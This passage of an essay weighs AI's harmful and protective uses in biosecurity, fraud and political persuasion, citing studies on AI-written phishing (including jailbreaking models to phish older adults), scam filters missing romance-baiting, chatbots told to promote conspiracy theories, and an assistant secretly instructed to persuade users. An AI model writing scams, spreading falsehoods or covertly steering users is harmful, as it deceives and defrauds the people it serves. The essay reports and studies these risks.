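The two-day figure also leaves out years of earlier work. Researchers already knew from related coronaviruses which protein to target and how to keep it stable, and they had already tested the mRNA method. Design is still the main obstacle for some other diseases, such as HIV, where decades of research have not produced an effective vaccine. AI could therefore save years on a poorly understood pathogen, but almost no time on a familiar one.

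Recent evidence on which steps AI shortens mostly covers design and planning. Bengio and colleagues report that AI tools can generate new protein designs far faster than people can, which speeds up research even though many designs fail in the laboratory. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise tested only written plans. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant in June 2025, but faster review would have saved little time in 2020, when the agency authorized Moderna's vaccine only 18 days after the company applied.

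AI may also help with the longer steps of vaccine development, for example by predicting where infections will rise so that a trial can recruit there, or by finding faults in a production line. No published study appears to have measured how much time AI saves between sequencing a pathogen's genome and authorizing a vaccine.

CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut that time to 100 days. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* presents this 100 Days Mission as a way to make rapid designs like those of 2020 useful in later pandemics. The target is 242 days shorter than Moderna's 342, and faster design could save at most two of those days. The three months of waiting during the trial would take up nearly all of the 100 days.

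CEPI's plan therefore relies on work done before an outbreak, such as developing and testing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses. AI may be most useful to vaccine makers at that stage, because a better design tool could help them prepare for more virus families, and they could run early trials without the time pressure of an epidemic.

### Does biology favor attackers?

The second *International AI Safety Report* cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and adds that AI may increase that advantage. As its subtitle indicates, the study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025) by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, identifies and describes "high-level asymmetries" between the two sides rather than measuring how often either succeeds. One such study is weak evidence for so broad a claim, so the claim depends on how good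 the reasons for it are.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) sets out three common reasons to think that biological attack is easier than defense. Microbes can spread widely before anyone develops and distributes a countermeasure. Repairing a living body is harder than damaging it, and a medicine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. An attacker can choose among many threats, while a defender has to be ready for all of them.

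The argument from speed is strong for contagious diseases, as the COVID-19 timeline confirms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same argument, that cures would lag behind new threats. It does not apply in the same way to toxins, which do not spread between people. Even for a contagious disease, a vaccine is only one possible response, and earlier detection also helps. If infections double every five days, officials who detect an outbreak 15 days earlier start with an eighth as many infections.

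Medicines must also be safe, which is why clinical trials take so long. But attackers also face slow steps, because they need equipment, materials and practical skill. In the largest laboratory trial, beginners gained little from AI on the trial's central tasks. AI-generated designs often fail for attackers too, and a supplier may refuse their DNA order.

Having to prepare for every threat is a serious problem for vaccines, because most protect against only one disease or a few related ones. It is much less of a problem for defenses that don't depend on knowing the pathogen. The three reasons therefore make a good case that attackers have an advantage over defenders who wait for an outbreak and then design a cure, but not that they have one over every kind of defense.

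Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology. But *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* quotes a passage in which he calls it "conceivable" that future technology could shift the balance toward defense.

### Defenses that work against many threats

Clean indoor air is a good example, because filters remove particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus they carry. According to EA Crux Project, lamps that emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, can inactivate more than 95% of airborne pathogens in occupied rooms without harming people. Infections would fall by less than that, because people also infect each other at close range and in places without lamps.

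A well-fitted N95 mask filters out at least 95% of very small test particles, whatever they contain. Laboratories can also look for unfamiliar genetic material in samples such as wastewater, instead of testing only for known diseases. This can reveal an outbreak before doctors recognize it.

None of these measures has to be perfect, because their effects multiply. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. Cleaner air that halves transmission would bring the number down to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. If masks independently halved it again, the number would fall to 0.75 and the outbreak would shrink. These measures don't require anyone to design something new for the pathogen, and even if they only slow the spread, they gain time to develop a vaccine.

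DNA order screening belongs partly in this group, because the same software checks orders for many hazards. But the gap that Wittmann and colleagues found shows that screening depends more on knowing the threat than an air filter does. Gronvall calls it only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats screening as one part of a wider system that includes detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and responding to them.

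AI can improve some of these defenses, for example by detecting unusual signals in disease data. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that such uses deserve at least as much attention as the threats. But the main obstacle for filters, lamps and masks is paying for them and putting them in place before an outbreak, and a better model does little to change that. Bengio and colleagues also caution that there is little concrete evidence of how well resilience measures work against AI-related threats.

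## Fraud: writing scams and detecting them

Criminals do not need a laboratory to use AI for fraud. They can send a convincing message as soon as a model has written it, and a detector can check it just as quickly. Fraud is therefore a natural place to look for harmful and beneficial uses of AI growing together. But a scam succeeds only when money moves, which usually involves a bank as well as the victim.

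### A phishing experiment that tested both sides

In phishing, a scammer poses as someone trustworthy in a message to get the recipient to click a link or give away information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how well AI could write and detect phishing emails. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of phishing email and recorded who clicked the link.

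| Source of the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

The experts' email is the best comparison for the AI's, because the ordinary email was barely tailored to its readers. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rates for AI and experts could differ by up to about 27 percentage points in either direction. The experiment is good evidence that AI far outperformed ordinary phishing, but not that it exactly matched the experts.

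AI's clearest advantage was saving labor. Researching one recipient and writing a personal email took people about 34 minutes, while the AI did both for about four cents. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. That estimate depends on the share of clicks that lead to a payment, which they took from ordinary marketing rather than measuring it.

In the defensive test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written the AI emails, judged 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. All ten of its misses were among 53 everyday phishing emails from public databases. It caught every email written by an AI or a human expert, so the emails that had fooled the most people were not the hardest for the model to detect. GPT-4o did much worse on the same emails.

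Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A model that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18.

The experiment supports the capability claim, since one model was good at both tasks. It does not settle the uplift claim, because nobody tested how many people would have clicked if the detector had been protecting their inboxes. Heiding and colleagues argue that language models strengthen attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders, but they base this largely on their economic model.

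### Older adults and long romance scams

Two of the same researchers later sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California (Heiding and Lermen, 2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*). Twelve people (11%) clicked a link in at least one email.

The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it does not measure uplift. It also does not show that older people are harder to fool than the university group, over half of whom clicked on AI-written emails. The two groups received different emails, and the older volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

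In romance-baiting scams, criminals build a friendship or romance with somebody online over weeks or months, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 people text with two partners for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI, but the participants thought both were human.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% to do so and the human partners 18%. Participants also reported trusting the AI more than the human partners (p = 0.007).

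These percentages correspond to ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human partner's. The same 22 people met both partners, so whether the difference is statistically significant depends on how many agreed to both requests. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If only three did, it gives p = 0.07. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trust result is therefore stronger evidence than the compliance result, and neither shows how often real victims would lose money.

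Gressel and colleagues also tested three filters that AI companies offer to developers. They generated 250 artificial conversations for each type of scam:

| Type of scam | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | About 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table leaves out alarms that the researchers judged mistaken. For example, OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a friendly remark for harassment. OpenAI and Google designed their filters mainly to find abusive language, so their failure is weak evidence about purpose-built scam detectors. The results for Meta's filter are more informative. It did well when a scammer made threats or asked for money, but the romance-baiting conversations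 covered only the weeks of friendly talk beforehand. No single message was suspicious, and the filters judged each message separately. A detector that followed the whole relationship might do better, but it would have to read many innocent private conversations.

Criminals are already using these tools. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used AI in their daily work. None described an AI running a whole scam, however. Forced labor was still cheaper than paying for the models, and managers kept the final stage, when victims hand over large sums, for their most skilled staff. At the time of the interviews, AI was helping scammers work faster rather than replacing them. The cost barrier will weaken if models become cheaper.

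### Why a good detector may protect few people

Scam detectors have the same problem with false alarms as DNA order screening, because most messages are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of every 1,000,000 messages are scams, and that a detector catches 97% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 1,000 × 97% = 970
- False alarms: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

Only 970 of the 10,960 flagged messages, or about 9%, are scams. If the detector deletes everything it flags, people lose about ten legitimate messages for every scam it stops. If it only shows a warning, they will soon learn that most warnings are wrong. For half of the flagged messages to be scams, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of legitimate messages.

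Cheaper writing also helps scammers get past an excellent detector, because they can make up for blocked messages by sending more. If a detector misses 3% of scams, scammers can get as many through as they would without it by sending 33 times as many. That would be very expensive if each message took 34 minutes of work, but not if each cost four cents.

Many scams never pass through an email filter. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), only 1% of British cases in which criminals trick people into sending them money begin with an email, and these account for 7% of the losses. Another 66% of cases begin online, such as on social media, and 17% begin with a phone call or text. The figures are approximate, since victims do not always know where a scam began, and exclude card fraud, in which phishing may play a bigger part. Still, even a perfect email filter would probably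 prevent only a small part of this kind of fraud.

### What banks and phone companies can do

A bank can check a payment for signs of fraud without reading the scammer's messages. It knows what its customer normally pays, to whom and from which device, and it may know that other people have reported the receiving account. It can refuse a payment, hold it while staff call the customer, or freeze an account before the money leaves. Scammers can use AI to write better messages, but they can't see the bank's records or overrule its decision.

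Combining this information with a message detector can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose all 10,960 flagged messages lead to a payment, and the bank holds only the payments that also look unusual in its records. If this second check picks out 90% of the scams and 1% of the harmless payments, staff will have 873 scams and about 100 harmless payments to review, so almost nine in ten alarms will be real. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, so the combination works less well against scams in which both the messages and the payments look normal.

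Many of the defenses in UK Finance's report depend on such records and powers, or on people:

- Banks share reports of stolen money quickly, so that the receiving bank can freeze it.
- A scheme called Scam Signal gives banks live data from mobile networks.
- Branch staff learn to recognize customers who may be under a scammer's influence and can call the police. This prevented an estimated £58.8 million of losses in 2025.
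- A police unit that the industry funds prevented an estimated £273 million of losses.

Defenders can also step in after a scam has started. British victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average, so a warning after the second or third could still prevent most of the loss. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI has notified more than 8,000 people who were falling for cryptocurrency investment scams, and that the FBI says this reduced losses by over $500 million. That is roughly $60,000 per person, though the estimate depends on a guess about what the victims would otherwise have paid.

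These advantages are spread across many organizations. The bank sees the payment, the phone company sees the call and the social media company sees the advertisement. UK Finance reports that when it shared intelligence with a major online platform in a test, detection of fraudulent advertisements rose by 30%. In the United States, at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, but GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026) found that each works largely on its own.

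### Fraud prevented and fraud lost

British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorized fraud in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. In this kind of fraud, a criminal uses somebody's card or account without permission. Another £703 million got through, so banks stopped about 70% of what criminals tried to steal, up from 67% a year earlier. Prevented fraud therefore rose both because criminals tried to steal more and because banks stopped a larger share.

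It would be wrong to set the £1.68 billion against Britain's total fraud losses of £1.28 billion. That total includes £576 million of authorized fraud, in which criminals trick customers into making the payment themselves, and the prevention figure leaves this kind out. Losses from the two kinds are moving in opposite directions:

| Kind of fraud in Britain | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
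| Unauthorized | £703 million | −5% |
| Authorized, with payment diverted from a genuine recipient | £139 million | About −13% |
| Authorized, with payment to a dishonest seller, investment or partner | £437 million | +35% |

Banks are good at stopping diverted payments because they can check whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay. That check doesn't protect a victim who has chosen to pay the scammer. UK Finance also says that people who believe in an investment tend to ignore warnings, and that these scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual. Romance and investment scams can therefore get past banks much as romance-baiting got past the message filters, because each step looks normal.

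Some of the 35% increase comes from old scams. UK Finance records a loss when somebody confirms the fraud, which can be years after the first payment. UK Finance does not think this delay explains the whole increase.

None of these figures measures what AI adds to defense. The £1.68 billion covers all the fraud that banks stopped, with or without AI. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, says in the same report that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. If that is right, banks may also be stopping a growing share of authorized fraud, since losses rose by only 19%. Independent data on attempts is still needed, because this count comes from a seller.

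### Who pays for fraud, and who invests in stopping it

Whether a company buys better defenses depends partly on who bears the loss. Suppose a bank could spend £1 million on checks that would prevent £3 million in fraud losses. If customers bear all the losses, the bank saves nothing directly. If the bank has to refund half the losses, it saves £1.5 million, which is more than the checks cost.

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment companies to reimburse eligible victims of authorized fraud, with the sending and receiving companies sharing the cost, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). This change gives the receiving company a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. The rule covers payments of up to £85,000 that individuals, charities and very small businesses make between British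 accounts.

An independent evaluation by the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that the policy reduced losses by £73 million a year. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* puts the added cost to payment companies at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The companies reported stronger controls on both sending and receiving money, and fraud fell most at the companies where it had been highest. This fits the argument about incentives, though Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) says the rule was not the only reason companies acted.

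The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule, found no sign that customers had become significantly less cautious, as they might if they expected a refund. In the first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money they lost in cases the rule covers.

UK Finance reports that authorized fraud rose by £92 million in 2025, the first full year of the rule. This figure and the estimated fall of £73 million can both be right, because the evaluation estimates the policy's effect, and losses might have risen even more without it. UK Finance objects that the evaluation undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims are slow to discover. UK Finance also counts payments that the rule does not cover. The consumer group Which? points to a sharp rise in fraud by transfers abroad and between accounts at the same bank, which the rule also excludes. If scammers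 switched to these transfers to avoid stronger checks, the true fall is smaller than £73 million.

The rule does not make social media or phone companies pay. A platform that spends £1 million to remove fraudulent advertisements may save bank customers much more, but it receives none of the savings and loses the advertising revenue. UK Finance, which represents banks, wants these companies to contribute. Banks would benefit, but the argument is sound for scams that start online. The bank sees only a customer who is determined to pay, while the platform may be able to stop the scam before the victim begins to trust the scammer.

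### How much of the loss comes from AI

Reported losses are rising much faster in the United States than in Britain:

| Source | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Losses linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $20.9 billion | +26% | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | $15.9 billion | About +25% | Not separated in the total |
| UK Finance | £1.28 billion | +4% | Not separated in the total |

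The two American totals overlap because the FTC's database includes complaints to the FBI (FTC, *The Rising Scam Economy*, 2026), so adding them would count many losses twice. The percentage change comes from a later FTC announcement (2026), which rounds the total to $16 billion.

The FBI counted AI cases separately for the first time in 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts them at 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints, or 2.2%. Their average loss was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. About $632 million of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Losses in these scams tend to be large with or without AI, so the higher average does not mean that AI doubles what a scammer can steal.

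The FBI counts a case as AI-related when the complaint refers to AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling," and the FBI also says it may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the messages they received. In Gressel's experiment, nearly all participants who became suspicious of the AI partner still concluded it was human. But a complaint can also mention AI when the scammer used none, such as when the fake investment is presented as an AI trading program. The true figure is probably higher than $893 million, though nobody knows by how much.

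Estimates of unreported fraud add more uncertainty. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, and it has estimated that Americans may have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, of which $6.3 billion involved AI. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the $6.3 billion looks like the FBI's complaint data scaled up, not separate evidence about AI.

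Even a complete count of scams that involved AI would not measure marginal risk, because some of the scammers would have stolen the same money with messages they wrote themselves.

The timing of the increase also does not show that AI caused it. Losses reported to the FTC roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022, before most people had access to a capable chatbot, and then rose by about 80% over the next three years. AI may have contributed to the later rise. The FTC attributes the long-term trend largely to a sharp increase in the number of people who report losing $100,000 or more.

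Britain's experience supports the same conclusion. Its fraud losses were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, while losses reported to the FTC in the United States more than doubled, even though scammers could use the same AI models in both countries. The difference is partly due to how losses are counted, because British banks report confirmed fraud while the American figures rely on complaints. Stronger defenses in Britain may also explain some of the difference, but the reimbursement rule cannot account for most of it, since the gap had opened before the rule took effect.

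## Persuasion: one chatbot arguing for and against false beliefs

The main remedy for a false belief about politics or health is a better argument, whereas a bank can stop a fraudulent payment even when its customer believes the scammer. Since a chatbot can argue for or against a false belief, researchers can test directly whether the harmful use is as persuasive as the beneficial one.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot told to argue either for or against the theory, then asked for a new rating. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always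 meant arguing for the truth.

Choosing undecided people made the comparison fair. Believers and skeptics differ in many ways, and someone who starts at 90 has little room to move up. In the first experiment the average starting point was 55, which left similar room to move up or down.

### The earlier work on debunking

The method comes from experiments that tested only the beneficial use. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory explained why, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to their evidence. Among 2,044 believers, belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

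In 2026 *Science*, the journal that had published the study, warned readers about problems with the study's data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. The researchers issued corrected data in September, and the main findings stand. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

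In a newer replication, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that a debunking conversation lowered believers' ratings of the theory by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic. Most believers still leaned toward the theory afterward, though 23% of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

### The effect in each direction

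In the paired experiments, most models were about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking it. The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
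| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first row is the cleanest comparison because the model followed its instructions in nearly every conversation, whether it was debunking or promoting. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from debunking being about 1 point stronger to promotion being about 4 points stronger, so debunking is unlikely to have a large average advantage with that model.

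Costello and colleagues used no control group, because people in earlier control groups had barely changed their minds. If ratings tend to fall on their own, the experiments overstate the effect of debunking and understate the effect of promotion. Correcting for a drop of 1.4 points, as in the control group of *Just the Facts*, would change the figures in the first row to 15.0 for promotion and 10.7 for debunking. The drop was probably smaller here, since the participants in *Just the Facts* started with much stronger beliefs and so had further to fall.

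These results support the capability claim more directly than anything in biology or fraud. They nearly support the uplift claim too, but the researchers did not compare AI with human persuaders or ordinary websites. A skilled human conspiracy theorist might already be very persuasive, so AI might add less to promotion than the table suggests.

### Whether truth has an advantage

In the first experiment, debunking and promotion had equal average effects, but debunking produced more large shifts. It moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion more often produced a small shift, enough to make people think the theory might have some merit.

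Debunking had a much clearer advantage over promotion in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to post it. Debunking cut the share who would post in favor of the theory by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. With the three models in the lower half of the table, promotion raised the share who would post in favor by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. This may be because people worry about their reputations when they share a doubtful claim. But nobody actually posted anything, and a false belief can affect how someone votes or whether they get vaccinated even if they never share it.

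After the first experiment, the researchers told people in the promotion group that the chatbot had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. This correction lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Because the correction came immediately, the experiments could not measure how long a false belief would have lasted without it, so there is no two-month result for promotion to compare with the one for debunking.

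Participants, however, rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. This may be because they already found their theory partly credible, so the promoting chatbot agreed with them while the debunking one challenged them. A company whose chatbot misled people in this way might keep their trust, at least until they learned they had been misled.

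### Persuasion and accuracy

What makes a chatbot persuasive helps explain why truth has no advantage on average. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (later published in *Science*), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

The models were most persuasive when they offered a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, despite widespread concern about personalized propaganda. *Just the Facts* found that evidence also mattered for conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the usual conversation, but by only 3.8 when the model was told to persuade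 without evidence or reasoning.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its accuracy was about 13 points lower.

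When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones added to the persuasive effect. Falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly rather than what persuades people. The table fits this explanation, although three models are too few to prove it. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect of the three, with 41% of its claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest, with 89% false.

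If false claims persuade no better than true ones, an honest persuader loses little persuasive power by being accurate. The third paired experiment tested this by telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Compared with the same model without that instruction, arguing for false beliefs lost 62% of its effect and arguing against them lost about 15%, though the second drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The instruction has a Targetedness Ratio, the measure Anderljung and Hazell propose for restrictions, of about 4, because the percentage drop in the harmful effect was about four times the drop in the beneficial one.

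Part of the instruction's effect came from the roughly 15% of promotion conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against it. These conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the unrestricted version. It seems to have done this largely by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time would miss this kind of deception.

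A malicious user would leave the instruction out, so developers would have to build the restriction into the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible. When researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it complied in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Under the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied at least 88% of the time.

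Even if every leading developer copied GPT-5.2, propagandists would still have other models to use. In the 2025 study, extra training made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The paired experiments don't show how AI compares with a good human persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants discussed a British policy issue by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

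| Human persuaders | Effect (percentage points) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

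AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, three times as many as the restricted one. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

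In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. Unlike most laboratory studies of persuasion, this experiment involved real money, though the amounts were very small.

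The effects faded over the following months. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

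These experiments compare AI with human persuaders, which the paired experiments do not, but they do not compare good uses with bad ones. A charity and a dishonest campaign could both replace their writers with the same model. An organization that employs champion debaters would gain about 5 points per conversation by switching, and one that relies on untrained volunteers would gain about 8. AI therefore narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled persuaders, whatever they are arguing for.

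### Covert persuasion in everyday use

All these experiments paid people to discuss a chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began.

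For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion raised support for the side the assistant favored by about 1 percentage point, while a single conversation of open persuasion raised it by 21 points. The covert estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth the size of the open one.

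One reason was that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's assistant, but by the end 40% of the group had never seen basic income mentioned, and it had come up in only about 3.4% of conversations. They had chosen it because it relates to everyday worries about work and money. Abortion and immigration came up much less often than the economy.

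The covert effect is smaller partly because some people never saw the argument, but adjusting for them only doubles it, to about a fifth of the open effect. The covert arguments were also shorter. Sentences that mentioned basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument might have come weeks before the final survey. If the 21 points faded as much as the effects in the policy experiments, about 3 would remain after several months. One open conversation would still have a larger effect than eight weeks of covert persuasion, but the lasting ratio would be much smaller than 21 to 1.

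A small effect can also matter if it reaches enough people. A shift of 1 point among a million users amounts to 10,000 people. To change as many minds at 21 points per conversation, a campaign would need about 48,000 people to take part in an open discussion. The campaign would have to find those people, while the company that runs a popular chatbot already has its million users.

However, secrecy has a drawback for the company. Users of the covert assistant were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it noticeably less during the experiment, so the effect on usage may take time to appear.

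### Attention, money and corrections

Outside laboratory experiments, people rarely give a chatbot a chance to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About one in 200 concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Scammers create that chance by building trust over weeks, but a political campaign can seldom give each voter that much time.

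Campaigns also have to pay to get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is much smaller than the low cost of generating text might suggest.

Even an equal saving for both sides can change the result. Suppose one campaign has $3 million and its rival has $1 million. At $100 per voter, they persuade 30,000 and 10,000 people, a lead of 20,000 for the richer side. If AI cuts the cost to $50 for both, they persuade 60,000 and 20,000, and the lead doubles to 40,000. In this example, the uplift claim holds but the outcome claim fails. The lead would grow by less if both campaigns were competing for the same few undecided voters.

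Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could concentrate influence in this way, or by giving more of it to developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals. The charity experiment supports this last possibility, but a small charity would still have to get people to talk to the chatbot.

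Corrections also have to reach the people who were misled. In the first paired experiment, people who heard only the promoting chatbot ended 13.6 points above their starting belief, and people who also got the correction ended 5.8 points below it. With effects of that size, corrections would have to reach about 70% of the people misled to bring average belief back to its starting point. The threshold may well be higher outside the experiment, because the participants got a detailed rebuttal immediately and knew that the chatbot had deceived them.

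Many people probably would not look for a correction themselves. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot's help and could also check other sources. The two most common patterns were checking other sources for all six questions (82 people) and checking them for none (63 people). If people behave the same way with political claims, corrections will mostly reach those who already check what they read.

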